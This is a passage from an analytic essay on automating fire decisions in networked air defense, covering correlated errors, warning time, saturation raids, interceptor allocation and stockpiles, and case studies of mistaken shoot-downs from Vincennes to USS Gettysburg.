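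Automation also makes it possible for senior commanders to approve a rule that software applies across the network without asking anyone about each target. The Joint Chiefs already tell planners to establish conditions for "automatic permissions". They also accept that fast engagements may require automated aids, with operators who "manage by exception". But they warn that automated systems make mistakes, and they expect operators to use their own judgment.

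Delegating the decision to fire to one automatic rule differs from delegating it to many human crews because the rule can make the same mistake in every sector. Suppose ten sectors each contain a friendly drone of an unfamiliar type, and each sector's crew independently has a 10 percent chance of firing at its drone by mistake. On average the crews will fire at one drone, and the chance that they fire at all ten is one in ten billion. If one automatic rule instead covers all ten sectors and has a 10 percent chance of treating that type as hostile, the average is still one drone, but the chance of firing at all ten is 10 percent.

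Human crews share training, orders and often the same faulty track, so they are not really independent. Still, one crew may notice something that another misses and warn the others before they fire. Identical software lacks much of that variety. The Mitchell Institute's paper uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's concept of coupling, meaning how directly one part of a system affects another, and urges commanders to choose deliberately how tightly to connect their forces. An automatic rule for a whole theater connects them very tightly.

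A rule that allows automatic fire across a theater moves part of the decision to engage up the chain of command. A battalion officer cannot authorize automatic fire in sectors outside the battalion's authority, so the rule needs approval from someone with authority over the whole theater, probably the area air defense commander or the joint force commander. That person decides which kinds of target the system may attack, perhaps days in advance, but may never see the track that triggers a shot.

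A commander can withdraw a common rule from every sector at once, which could be faster and more reliable than calling dozens of crews. But the change has to reach every command post. A post that loses its link to headquarters while it still controls radars and launchers could keep firing under a permission the commander has canceled. Software could prevent this by letting the permission expire unless headquarters renews it, but an enemy could then turn off the automatic defense by jamming the link.

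## Speed, saturation and the choice of what to defend

The case for automatic fire at close range assumes that crews won't always have time to judge each target, which is why commanders approve automatic rules in advance. A network gives crews more time against a single missile because it can detect the missile much earlier, but an attacker can take that extra time away by sending many weapons at once.

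### How much time a higher radar gives

By the horizon formula used earlier, a ship's radar 20 meters above the water detects a missile flying at 5 meters from about 28 kilometers away. A missile moving at 300 meters per second covers that distance in 92 seconds. A radar aircraft at 7,600 meters detects the same missile from about 368 kilometers away, which is 20 minutes of flight.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. The interceptor needs time to fly out, and the aircraft's radar may not pick up a small missile against the waves until it is well inside the horizon. Suppose, as in the earlier airfield example, that the defenders want to hit the missile 10 kilometers away with an interceptor that flies at 1.03 kilometers per second. For a detection distance of d kilometers and a missile speed of v kilometers per second, the number of seconds left for a decision is

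t = (d − 10) / v − 10 / 1.03.

The table includes a case where the aircraft detects the missile at half the horizon distance, and a second missile three times as fast.

| Detection | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| By the ship, at 28 km | 49 seconds | 10 seconds |
| By the aircraft, at 184 km | 9.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| By the aircraft, at 368 km | almost 20 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

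With only ten seconds to respond, a crew can do little except let the machine fire or stop it, but three minutes is enough time to check the track, consult another ship's crew and still give the order to fire. A working network therefore removes much of the reason for automatic fire against a single low-flying missile, even a supersonic one.

However, the aircraft must be in the air and the data link must work. If jamming cuts the link, the crew again has 49 seconds or less. The time available therefore varies from track to track, and software can calculate it. A commander could allow automatic fire only when less than, say, 30 seconds remain for a decision, and require an order in all other cases. This would limit automatic fire to the cases the premise covers, although the system would still fire automatically if a crew left a track unattended for nine minutes.

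Higher radars help much less against ballistic missiles, which climb so high that the horizon seldom hides them for long. The length of the flight limits the warning time instead. A missile on the most efficient path to a target 1,000 kilometers away takes about seven and a half minutes, if one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth. A forward radar can bring the warning time closer to that limit by detecting the missile sooner after launch.

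Attack drones, by contrast, leave defenders more time. A ground radar 20 meters high can detect a drone flying at 100 meters from about 60 kilometers away. At 50 meters per second, the drone needs 20 minutes to arrive. Jet engines are reducing this margin, but a drone flying twice as fast would still take 10 minutes, which is ample time to judge one drone. On November 7, 2026, Russia sent 172 drones against Ukraine along with several types of missile, and 137 of the drones had jet engines, according to NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with missiles and 172 drones* (2026).

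### How a large raid uses up the time

A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defense can handle one by one. Suppose one crew needs 20 seconds for each decision, and a new missile appears every 10 seconds. The crew falls 10 seconds further behind with every missile. If it must finish each decision within 49 seconds of the missile's appearance, as the lone ship must against the slower missile, it handles three and is too late for the fourth. With a limit of 9.5 minutes, it handles 56 before it is too late for one, and with almost 20 minutes, it handles 117.

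Early warning lets the crew survive a larger raid, but it doesn't let them work faster. However early the warning comes, a large enough raid will create a backlog that uses up the extra time.

A second crew would solve this problem, because two crews that divide the tracks can make a decision every 10 seconds and keep up indefinitely. A network makes it easier to divide the tracks, because command posts far apart can work from the same picture. Adding people is therefore another answer to saturation besides automation, at least until the raid grows too large for them or the crews become overloaded.

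Recent raids have been very large. According to CSIS, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or nearly 24 drones for every missile. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter that compiles both sides' reports, counts 6,421 Russian drones and at least 159 missiles for November 2026. Among the largest attacks that month, one included 707 drones and another included 84 missiles. The missile count is doubtful because the newsletter also reports that Ukraine shot down at least 194 missiles.

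Ukraine now launches even bigger raids. Russia reported 1,336 Ukrainian drones in a single attack in mid-November 2026 (ABC News, *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Russia said it had shot down 1,246 drones overnight (CBS News, *At least 10 reported killed across Ukraine*, 2026).

Iran's attacks have followed a similar course. The Israeli military counted more than 300 drones and missiles on the night of April 13–14, 2024, and about 180 ballistic missiles on October 1 of that year. In the 12-day war of June 2025, Iran fired around 550 ballistic missiles at Israel, according to news reports cited in CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*.

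The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, brought much heavier attacks on the Gulf states. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) detected 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones on the first day (Binnie, *Iran conflict 2026*, 2026). By the fourth day, Iran had launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles across the region (Park, *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*). Launches then fell sharply, partly because US and Israeli aircraft were attacking Iran's launchers.

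| Attack | Period | Drones | Missiles | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia on Ukraine | October 2025 | about 5,300 | 222 | 178 |
| Iran on the UAE | February 28, 2026 | 209 | 137 | 346 |
| Iran on all targets | First four days of the 2026 war | over 2,000 | 500 | over 625 |
| Russia on Ukraine | November 2026 | 6,421 | at least 159 | 219 |

These counts come mostly from governments at war, and some mix up different quantities. Khaleej Times' *UAE intercepts 17 ballistic missiles, 35 drones after US-Iran ceasefire* (2026) reports that the UAE had intercepted 563 missiles and 2,256 drones by April 8. Long War Journal's *Iran’s war against regional states* gives the same numbers for the weapons the country faced. Both can be right only if the UAE stopped every weapon, but it had reported that 14 drones got past its defenses on the first day.

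National totals are also a poor measure of what a single crew faced. If 707 drones arrived evenly over a ten-hour night, Ukraine as a whole would face one every 51 seconds, and dozens of crews would share them. But attackers try to make many weapons arrive together at one place, and public reports rarely show how many did so within a given minute.

People still do much of the shooting. Park reports that the Gulf states mainly used helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft and short-range ground weapons against drones, and kept their Patriot missiles for ballistic and cruise missiles. A pilot who shoots down a drone is making an individual decision. Even so, the UAE and Kuwait reported stopping most of what Iran launched, and Ukraine brought down about 82 percent of Russia's drones in November 2026, by Owl Insight's count.

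So the raids support the premise only in part. They are strong evidence that an attacker can send more weapons than one crew can judge individually, but weaker evidence that a whole network of crews cannot keep up. The premise is most convincing when ballistic missiles arrive close together, because crews have only minutes to respond and few weapons can stop such missiles. Slow drones arrive in greater numbers but leave more time for each decision. This difference is consistent with the manufacturer's suggestion, which Barone describes, that the system fire on ballistic missiles automatically while people handle the harder decisions.

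Mixed raids are harder to divide up this way. In July 2026, a ballistic missile got through the defenses in Jordan and killed US troops during a combined barrage of missiles and drones, according to an official cited in *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026). The account does not establish whether the drones distracted the crews, used up interceptors or made no difference.

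### Three missiles and too few interceptors

Automatic fire can make up for a shortage of time but not of interceptors. If a raid contains more weapons than the defenders can stop, a person or a machine has to choose which ones to let through. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) describes a step for this case, called target selection, in which the defenders pick the most significant threats first.

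Weapon-target assignment turns that priority into a calculation. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives a version for a stock of identical interceptors. In simpler notation, the software minimizes the expected loss

L = Σ V(1 − p)ⁿ,

where the sum runs over all the incoming targets. V is the value of what a target threatens, p is the chance that one interceptor destroys it, and n is the number of interceptors fired at it. The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all of them miss, assuming that each hits or misses independently. The total number fired cannot exceed the number available.

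Suppose three cruise missiles are heading for an air base, a power station and a small port, which the defenders value at 10, 8 and 2. Each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying the missile it is fired at. Without interceptors, the expected loss is 20. The first interceptor fired at the missile heading for the base prevents an expected loss of 10 × 0.8 = 8. A second helps only if the first misses, so it prevents 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The table gives the expected loss that each shot prevents.

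| Shot at the same missile | Air base (10) | Power station (8) | Port (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Second | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.32 |

If the interceptors are identical, the software can find the best plan by repeatedly picking the largest number left in the table. These numbers are called marginal returns, and *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), a paper on sharing the calculation among several units, is named after them.

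With four interceptors, the software fires two at the missile heading for the base and one at each of the others. The expected loss is 10 × 0.04 + 8 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4.

With three shots, the software uses the first two to defend the base and the power station. The third prevents a loss of 1.6 whether it defends the port or is a second shot for the base. Both allocations (1, 1, 1 and 2, 1, 0) leave an expected loss of 4.0.

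A small change in the port's value breaks the tie. The port gets the interceptor if its value is 2.1, but not if it is 1.9. Without the interceptor, the chance that the missile gets through to the people at the port rises from 20 percent to 100 percent. Using it as a second shot to defend the base lowers the chance there from 20 percent to 4 percent.

In this example, the port gets the third interceptor only if its value is greater than 10 × (1 − p), so the choice depends on both the port's value and the estimate of p. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success, the port's value would have to exceed 3. Even a fourth interceptor would then go to the power station as a second shot, because that prevents a loss of 1.68, while a first shot for the port prevents 1.4. An engineer who revises the estimate of p after a test may not realize that the change leaves a port undefended.

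The formula also depends on a prediction of where each missile is going. If a missile is equally likely to hit the base or the port, V is the average of 10 and 2, or 6. Pytlak and colleagues treat this threat assessment as a separate, earlier step, based on the object's type, its path and its distance from the defended area. An error in the assessment carries over into the assignment, even if the software does everything else well.

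### Setting the values in advance

Computers can make these assignments far faster than people can. The general problem, with weapons of different kinds, is NP-complete, which means no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. The best current methods still do well in practice. In one test by Pytlak and colleagues, a desktop-class processor assigned 1,000 weapons to 500 targets in under a second. A case with 10,000 of each took about three minutes, but no air defense has that many interceptors to assign at once.

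The software can also repeat the calculation as the battle changes. The same researchers solve the problem in stages, removing destroyed targets and used weapons before the next stage.

The calculation is therefore fast enough for automatic assignment, and a person who had to redo it by hand during a raid would only make the assignment worse. But the software takes V as given and cannot work out from radar data that an air base is worth five times as much as a port. People decide that when they set the values, perhaps weeks before the raid, and the software applies their decision in less than a second.

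Under the Joint Chiefs' manual, US commanders rank in advance the assets that matter most to a campaign, then draw up a shorter list of those that the available forces can defend. But the formula requires a numerical value for each asset, and a ranking gives only their order. The port ranks third whether its value is 2.1 or 1.9, yet the software defends it at 2.1 and abandons it at 1.9. If commanders supply only the ranking, a programmer may end up deciding how much more each asset is worth than the next.

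Setting the numbers in advance gives commanders time to discuss them calmly, lawyers time to review them, and an ally whose port has a low value a chance to object before the attack. An officer with 20 seconds to choose between a base and a port would have none of that help. The numbers also leave a record, which makes it easier to hold someone responsible for them afterwards.

These values can go out of date, though. The base is worth less once its aircraft have left, and the port is worth more if 3,000 evacuees are waiting there. A place that nobody thought to list has a value of zero, so the software will never defend it. An officer on the spot might notice such things, but an automatic system accounts for them only if someone changes the values.

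The choice of formula is also a judgment. Norkin also considers maximizing the probability of destroying every target. In the example with three interceptors, this means firing one at each missile, because leaving the port undefended would make complete success impossible. The values of the three places no longer affect the allocation. Another of his formulas sets a minimum probability of destruction for selected targets. If commanders require at least 95 percent for the missiles threatening the base and the power station, each of those missiles needs two interceptors. That uses all four and leaves none for the port, which the original formula would have defended.

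*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (November 2025) proposes having a large language model help make the assignments as conditions change, as a response to swarms, deception and other factors that make the problem harder. A language model might adapt better to situations nobody planned for, such as the evacuees at the port. But commanders can read and dispute a list of values before a battle, whereas they would have to infer a model's priorities from its choices.

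A lone ship never has to choose what to defend. It may decide which of two missiles to shoot first, but both threaten the same ship. In a network, the software may use an interceptor at a port to defend an air base 60 kilometers away, if both are within range. Before the launchers were connected, a battery at the port would probably have fired at whatever was coming toward it.

The argument from speed therefore justifies only part of what an automatic theater defense does. People may not have time to pair each interceptor with a missile during an attack, but they usually have plenty of time beforehand to decide what the defense should protect. CSIS argues that software that selects and engages targets should count as a weapon system, separate from the munitions it directs. If so, the table of values is part of that weapon system, and anyone who reviews the software needs to review the table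 too.

### Keeping interceptors for the next raid

The basic formula assigns no value to interceptors held in reserve. Each additional interceptor fired reduces the expected loss a little, so the software fires all of them. Pytlak and colleagues acknowledge that no one does this in practice, for economic reasons.

Shoot-look-shoot, in which the defenders fire a second interceptor only if the first misses, saves some interceptors when there is time for it. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying a missile, two fired together destroy it with 96 percent probability. Shoot-look-shoot achieves the same probability, as Norkin shows for the general case, but uses only 1.2 interceptors on average.

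The benefit is larger when the defenders can move the saved interceptor to another target. In the example with three interceptors, suppose they fire one to defend the base and one to defend the power station, check the results, then use the third where it prevents the greatest loss. There is a 64 percent chance that both shots hit, which frees the third for the port. The expected loss falls from 4.0 to about 1.95. A radar aircraft provides extra minutes, but the more of them a person spends on the first decision, the fewer remain for a second shot.

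Saving interceptors for a later raid requires a judgment about the future. Suppose the defenders have four interceptors tonight, no resupply is coming, and a second raid just like the first will follow tomorrow with probability q. The expected loss from one raid is 20 with no interceptors, 12 with one, 5.6 with two, 4.0 with three and 2.4 with four. The total expected loss over both nights is:

| Interceptors held back | Total expected loss | Best when q is |
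|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 + 20q | below 20 percent |
| 1 | 4.0 + 12q | 20 to 25 percent |
| 2 | 5.6 + 5.6q | above 25 percent |

Whether the port is defended tonight depends on an intelligence estimate of the chance of a second raid tomorrow. If the defenders put that chance at 15 percent, they should fire all four interceptors tonight, including one to protect the port. At 30 percent, they should hold two back, which leaves none for the port.

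Another way to keep interceptors in reserve is to count their cost. Norkin adds the cost of the weapons to the expected loss, so the software fires only when a shot is expected to prevent more loss than the interceptor costs. If each interceptor cost 1.7 on the example's scale, the software would fire two and leave the other two in the launcher, and the port would again have no defense.

An Iranian Shahed-136 drone costs roughly $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million, according to Korte (2026) in the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes. The interceptor protects whatever the drone would have hit, which may be worth far more than $4 million. The 80-to-1 price ratio therefore does not prove that the defender is losing, although people often cite it as proof. The better objection to using a Patriot on a drone is that the defender may then have none left for a ballistic missile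 an hour later, which cheaper weapons cannot stop.

An attacker who understands the rules can exploit them by sending cheap drones toward a high-value place, which will draw interceptors away from lower-value ones or empty the launchers before the real attack. Some researchers therefore model the attacker as a player who responds to the defense. *Distributed Marginal Return* cites a missile defense game in which defenders anticipate the attacker's strategy when choosing where to place their launchers. An automatic rule is easier to exploit than a varied group of crews, because the attacker can probe it repeatedly and get the same response each time.

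### A shortage across theaters

These choices have become urgent because real interceptor stocks are small. The Army's THAAD system had received 534 interceptors by mid-2025, according to CSIS. Eight batteries with 48 interceptors each would hold 384, leaving 150 for reloads. US forces reportedly fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors in the June 2025 war, along with about 80 of the Navy's SM-3 interceptors. Replacing 150 THAAD interceptors would have used up the reserve, and CSIS expected no new US deliveries until April 2027.

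The 2026 war used far more. Korte reports CSIS estimates that by late July US forces had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of the prewar stock, and 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors, down from 452. The prewar figure of 452 is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate, which would leave 384 (534 minus 150). All these numbers are approximate because CSIS works from public budget documents, which record purchases and deliveries but not what remains. A US official told ABC News that the numbers roughly matched the estimated rates of use (*US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates*, 2026).

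Replacing interceptors is slow. According to CSIS figures cited by ABC News, production is 183 Patriot interceptors a year, and delivery takes about three and a half years from contract. Crissy reports internal Pentagon estimates that more than 1,200 had been used by April, which is over six years of production at that rate. The Army has since expanded its contract with the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, into a seven-year deal worth $58 billion. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* (2026) reports that the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George, had already warned before the war that the shortage would last into 2030.

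The Pentagon disputes that this limits its operations. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told ABC News that the military "has everything it needs to execute" the president's orders. The two positions are partly compatible. After the first phase of the war, CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* judged that the United States had enough munitions for any plausible course of the fighting with Iran but had become vulnerable in a possible conflict in the western Pacific. *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026) describes a new CSIS report that repeated the concern about China in November.

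An interceptor fired in one theater is therefore unavailable in another. In August 2026, US and NATO officials said the shortage of advanced interceptors in Europe, caused mainly by the war with Iran, was "beyond critical", according to PBS News' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026). The Economist's *What happens when interceptor missiles run out?* (2026) reported that Kyiv was running out of Patriot missiles at the same time. Switzerland expected its order to arrive up to seven years late. Lockheed Martin could not guarantee foreign customers a delivery date because the Pentagon can divert missiles they have ordered.

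Presidents and defense ministers decide whether to send interceptors to an air base in the Gulf, an apartment block in Kyiv or a port in Taiwan, usually without writing down a number for what each is worth. A commander in the Gulf can't weigh those places against each other. Interceptor stocks may even affect whether a country chooses to fight. Crissy cites a New York Times report that fear of running low was one reason President Donald Trump put off a major escalation against Iran in July. Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli general, cautioned in the same article that outsiders can't know whether it was the decisive reason.

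Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that low stocks may force commanders in the region to "take more risks with interceptions". They might fire one interceptor instead of two, or let a missile through if it seems likely to land somewhere unimportant. Navy ships with suitable missiles are generally too far away to help.

A ship's captain also has to ration interceptors, but the ones saved will defend the same ship. In a theater, the people left undefended tonight may not be the ones the saved interceptors protect next month. An automatic system would also have to follow the rationing policy. If commanders tell it to stop firing when 20 interceptors are left, it will let the next missile through unless someone with the authority to use the reserve can intervene in time.

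## Identification and the record of mistaken shoot-downs

Software that assigns interceptors to targets relies on the label already attached to each track. If the label is wrong, a faster defense hits the wrong aircraft sooner. The case for automatic fire assumes that an attack is recognizable and that a mistake can harm only what is nearby. Both assumptions can be checked against five mistaken shoot-downs between 1988 and 2026.

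### How a missile's path identifies it

A missile that is going to hit a ship must fly toward it, so its bearing from the ship hardly changes as it approaches. The bearing of an object that will pass to one side changes more. For example, if an object is 25 kilometers away, moves at 300 meters per second and will miss the ship by 5 kilometers, its bearing changes by about 1.6 degrees in ten seconds. That is nearly eight times the typical error of 0.2 degrees assumed earlier for a ship's radar, so the ship can distinguish such an object from an incoming missile within seconds, using only its own radar.

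Height and speed rule out most of what remains, because very few friendly or civilian aircraft fly 5 meters above the waves at nearly the speed of sound. An object flying that way is dangerous whoever launched it, so the crew doesn't need to know where it came from.

Aircraft are harder to judge. An airliner whose route passes over a ship also keeps a steady bearing, and a pilot returning to a carrier flies toward it. The defenders have to work out what the aircraft is and what its pilot intends, but its path reveals little about either.

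In a theater, almost every aircraft is flying toward something the network defends. Friendly pilots head for air bases and airliners head for cities, so flying toward a defended place is no longer much evidence of an attack.

### What else can identify an aircraft

IFF equipment can send several kinds of reply, called modes. Mode II is military, Mode III is common to military and civilian aircraft, and Mode IV is military and encrypted. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) treats only Mode IV as decisive, and even Mode IV is decisive only when there is a valid reply. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, an airliner, or a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken or switched off. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* raises this last case as a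 possible cause of mistaken shots.

Defenders therefore combine IFF with other clues. The 1988 inquiry shows how each of them can mislead.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mode II reply | Military aircraft | The reply may come from a different aircraft |
| Mode III reply | Often an airliner | Any aircraft can send one, and Iranian military aircraft did |
| Flight schedule | Airliner | Flights leave late, and ships may lack current schedules |
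| Position in an air route | Airliner | Routes covered at least half the Gulf, and Iraqi attackers used them |
| Steady climb | Probably not an attack | Crews can misread or misreport height |
| No radar emissions | Not a fighter using its radar | A fighter pilot can leave the radar off |
| No answer to radio warnings | Possibly hostile | The pilot may be on another frequency |

Weak evidence is more dangerous when attackers are rare. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. Suppose that software recognizes all nine missiles but mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would mislabel about four friendly aircraft, nearly a third of the objects it labels as missiles. To bring that share below 1 percent, the software could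 mistake no more than about one sortie in 450,000.

If a lone ship uses the same software and meets ten missiles and ten harmless aircraft, it can expect only one false label for every 10,000 correct ones. An attack is easier to recognize at sea partly because so little else is there. A theater defense lacks that advantage, even if its sensors are just as good.

### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

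On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had entered Iranian waters.

Aegis tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings show the airliner climbing steadily and sending only one IFF code, the civilian one the airport had assigned. The table lists those recordings alongside the crew's actions.

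| Time (UTC) | Distance from ship | Height recorded by Aegis | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | 900 feet | Labeled it "unknown assumed enemy," as orders required for tracks from Iran |
| 06:50 | 63 km | 6,160 feet | Reported a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 54 km | 7,000 feet | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turned away |
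| 06:52 | 37 km | about 10,000 feet | Captain held fire, and warnings continued |
| 06:53 | 30 km | 11,230 feet | Was about to give another warning when a nearby US frigate gave one; reports of a descent began soon afterwards |
| 06:54 | 22 km | 12,370 feet | Captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 15 km | 13,500 feet | First missile hit |

The F-14 label probably came from a signal sent by an aircraft on the ground. An operator had pointed an IFF device at the airliner as it took off, but the area from which the device accepted replies stayed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds instead of moving with the airliner. A military aircraft there could have sent the Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The operator attributed the code to the airliner and announced an F-14, although Aegis never recorded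 a Mode II reply from the airliner's track.

The Link 11 data link was another possible source of confusion. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474. The frigate USS *Sides*, about 33 kilometers away, reported the same aircraft as track 4131. The cruiser's computer correctly matched the two reports, adopted 4131 and sent the network a command to drop 4474. About three minutes later, the British warship HMS *Manchester* joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Anyone aboard *Vincennes* who called up the old number after that would have seen the wrong aircraft.

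Cox (2018), director of the Navy's history office, states in *The Fog of War* that this is what happened. In his account, the captain asked about 4474, and the crew answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the other aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry rejected the idea of a track mix-up on the link because it found no period when two aircraft had the same number. It attributed the reports of a descent to stress and misreading. A later Naval Postgraduate School paper, *The Vicennes incident*, examines swapped track numbers as one possible explanation.

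The inquiry's timeline partly supports Cox. It lists the friendly aircraft's speed as 448 knots and the airliner's as about 380, and the ship's report after the shooting gave the target's speed as 445. But that report also put the target at 7,800 feet, and the inquiry traced one operator's memory of that altitude to the airliner's fall after the missile hit. Records confirm that 4474 was reused, but they don't establish how this affected the captain.

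Captain William Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of the possible threat. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment. Rogers's main air defense adviser passed on the reports of a descent without checking the correct height on the console in front of him. General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, thought the last such report "may have been pivotal." Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still unidentified, silent and getting closer.

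David Carlson, the captain of *Sides*, had nearly the same data and judged that the aircraft was not a threat. It was climbing, slow and emitting no radar signals. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* quotes his reaction when he heard that *Vincennes* intended to fire: "He must know something I don't know." His specialists had identified a commercial IFF code, but that information did not reach him in time. The link carried the track to both ships, but neither captain learned how the other had interpreted it.

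Several small changes might have prevented the shot. The inquiry suggested displaying aircraft altitude on the ship's large screens and making the IFF device follow the selected track. It also concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

That conclusion is a reason to trust the machine's measurements, but it doesn't show whether automatic fire would have done better. A rule to fire at any "assumed enemy" that came within 37 kilometers would have destroyed the airliner sooner than Rogers did. A rule that also required the target to be descending would have spared it, but might have let through a real attacker that stayed high.

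### Patriot in 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado returning to an air base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The second was a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* on April 2. All three crew members died.

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's transmissions, and the other as a ballistic missile. The Army had not assigned Patriot to defend against aircraft in this war, but the batteries could fire at anti-radiation missiles to protect themselves, so one of the two shots was mistaken self-defense.

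The network provided little information that could have corrected these labels. The board found that Patriot, AWACS aircraft and Aegis ships could not reliably match one another's tracks, and that a battery could be "very much alone." Some batteries had only a weak connection even to their own battalion. Mode IV had also "performed very poorly," as it had in many training exercises. For the Tornado, a British defense ministry report quoted by The Register (2004) cites a failure linked to the aircraft's IFF system. It also cites the inexperience of the US crew, who lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft.

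The board called Patriot's operating procedures "largely automatic," and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had declined.

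The board recommended fixing Mode IV, setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. The batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success, and the board did not consider Patriot a failure. It thought the automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 friendly aircraft flew over 4,000 sorties for every missile.

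A US aircraft also fired on a Patriot battery during the war because the pilot mistook it for an enemy missile site. Aircraft and air defenses both had trouble identifying friendly forces.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian missile crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner about five minutes after it left Tehran's main airport, killing 176 people. The crew fired from a Tor-M1, a tracked launcher with its own radar. Iran itself wrote the official accident reports.

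The crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north. Iran's July 2020 report put the error at 107 degrees, and its final report at 105. AIN's *Iran says air defense system failings caused PS752 shootdown* (2020) explains that the misalignment made the departing airliner look like a hostile aircraft or missile heading toward the city.

A misaligned radar still measures distance correctly, so it can tell whether an object is coming closer to the launcher. But an error of 105 degrees makes an object 10 kilometers away appear about 16 kilometers from its true position, and its course is wrong by the same angle. A launcher that defends only itself might manage with that error, but one that defends a city cannot, because it has to know where the object is relative to the city.

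Centers elsewhere had information that could have saved the airliner. Iran's air defense coordination center had cleared the departure, and a military center had access to civilian radar and flight data, according to *Command and Control Failures*, part of a Canadian government report. When the launcher's operator tried to contact the coordination center, he heard nothing back and fired without the approval that Iranian procedure required. WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) says he fired again after the first missile had probably hit.

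The Canadian government's Forensic Team thinks Iran puts too much of the blame on this man. It argues in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that the next level of command should have noticed such a large misalignment, because if the launcher was already misaligned, earlier departures would have appeared in the wrong place too. It found no evidence of jamming and suggests that the communications system or the people running it may have been overloaded.

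Comparing the radar's track with a second radar's would have exposed the misalignment, since the two would have placed the same airliner many kilometers apart. Iran also had a rule against firing without contact with command, which would have prevented the launch even without that comparison if the launcher had enforced it.

### USS *Gettysburg* and the returning fighters

On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. After a mission against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, the fighters were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which *Gettysburg* was there to protect. Both crew members of the lost aircraft ejected and survived. According to Business Insider, the cruiser's crew had mistaken the two fighters for Houthi anti-ship missiles and had also targeted a third friendly aircraft without firing.

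In principle, this crew had the help that the Tor's operator lacked, because *Gettysburg* belonged to a carrier strike group whose own aircraft were in the air. But the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, and its secure communications often lost connection, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The Navy did not blame any single equipment failure.

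The command investigation put more of the blame on people and preparation. It found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it, the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports. *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days. A Navy statement quoted by Janes also cites a lack of "forceful backup," meaning that sailors did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. The Navy has a code word, "bittersweet," for suspected friendly fire, but commanders recognized the danger too late to use it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

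The case weakens the premise that an attack is recognizable, because it happened close to the ships under threat. The Houthis were firing missiles at warships in the area, so it was reasonable to expect an incoming missile, but a fighter returning to the carrier was at least as likely.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

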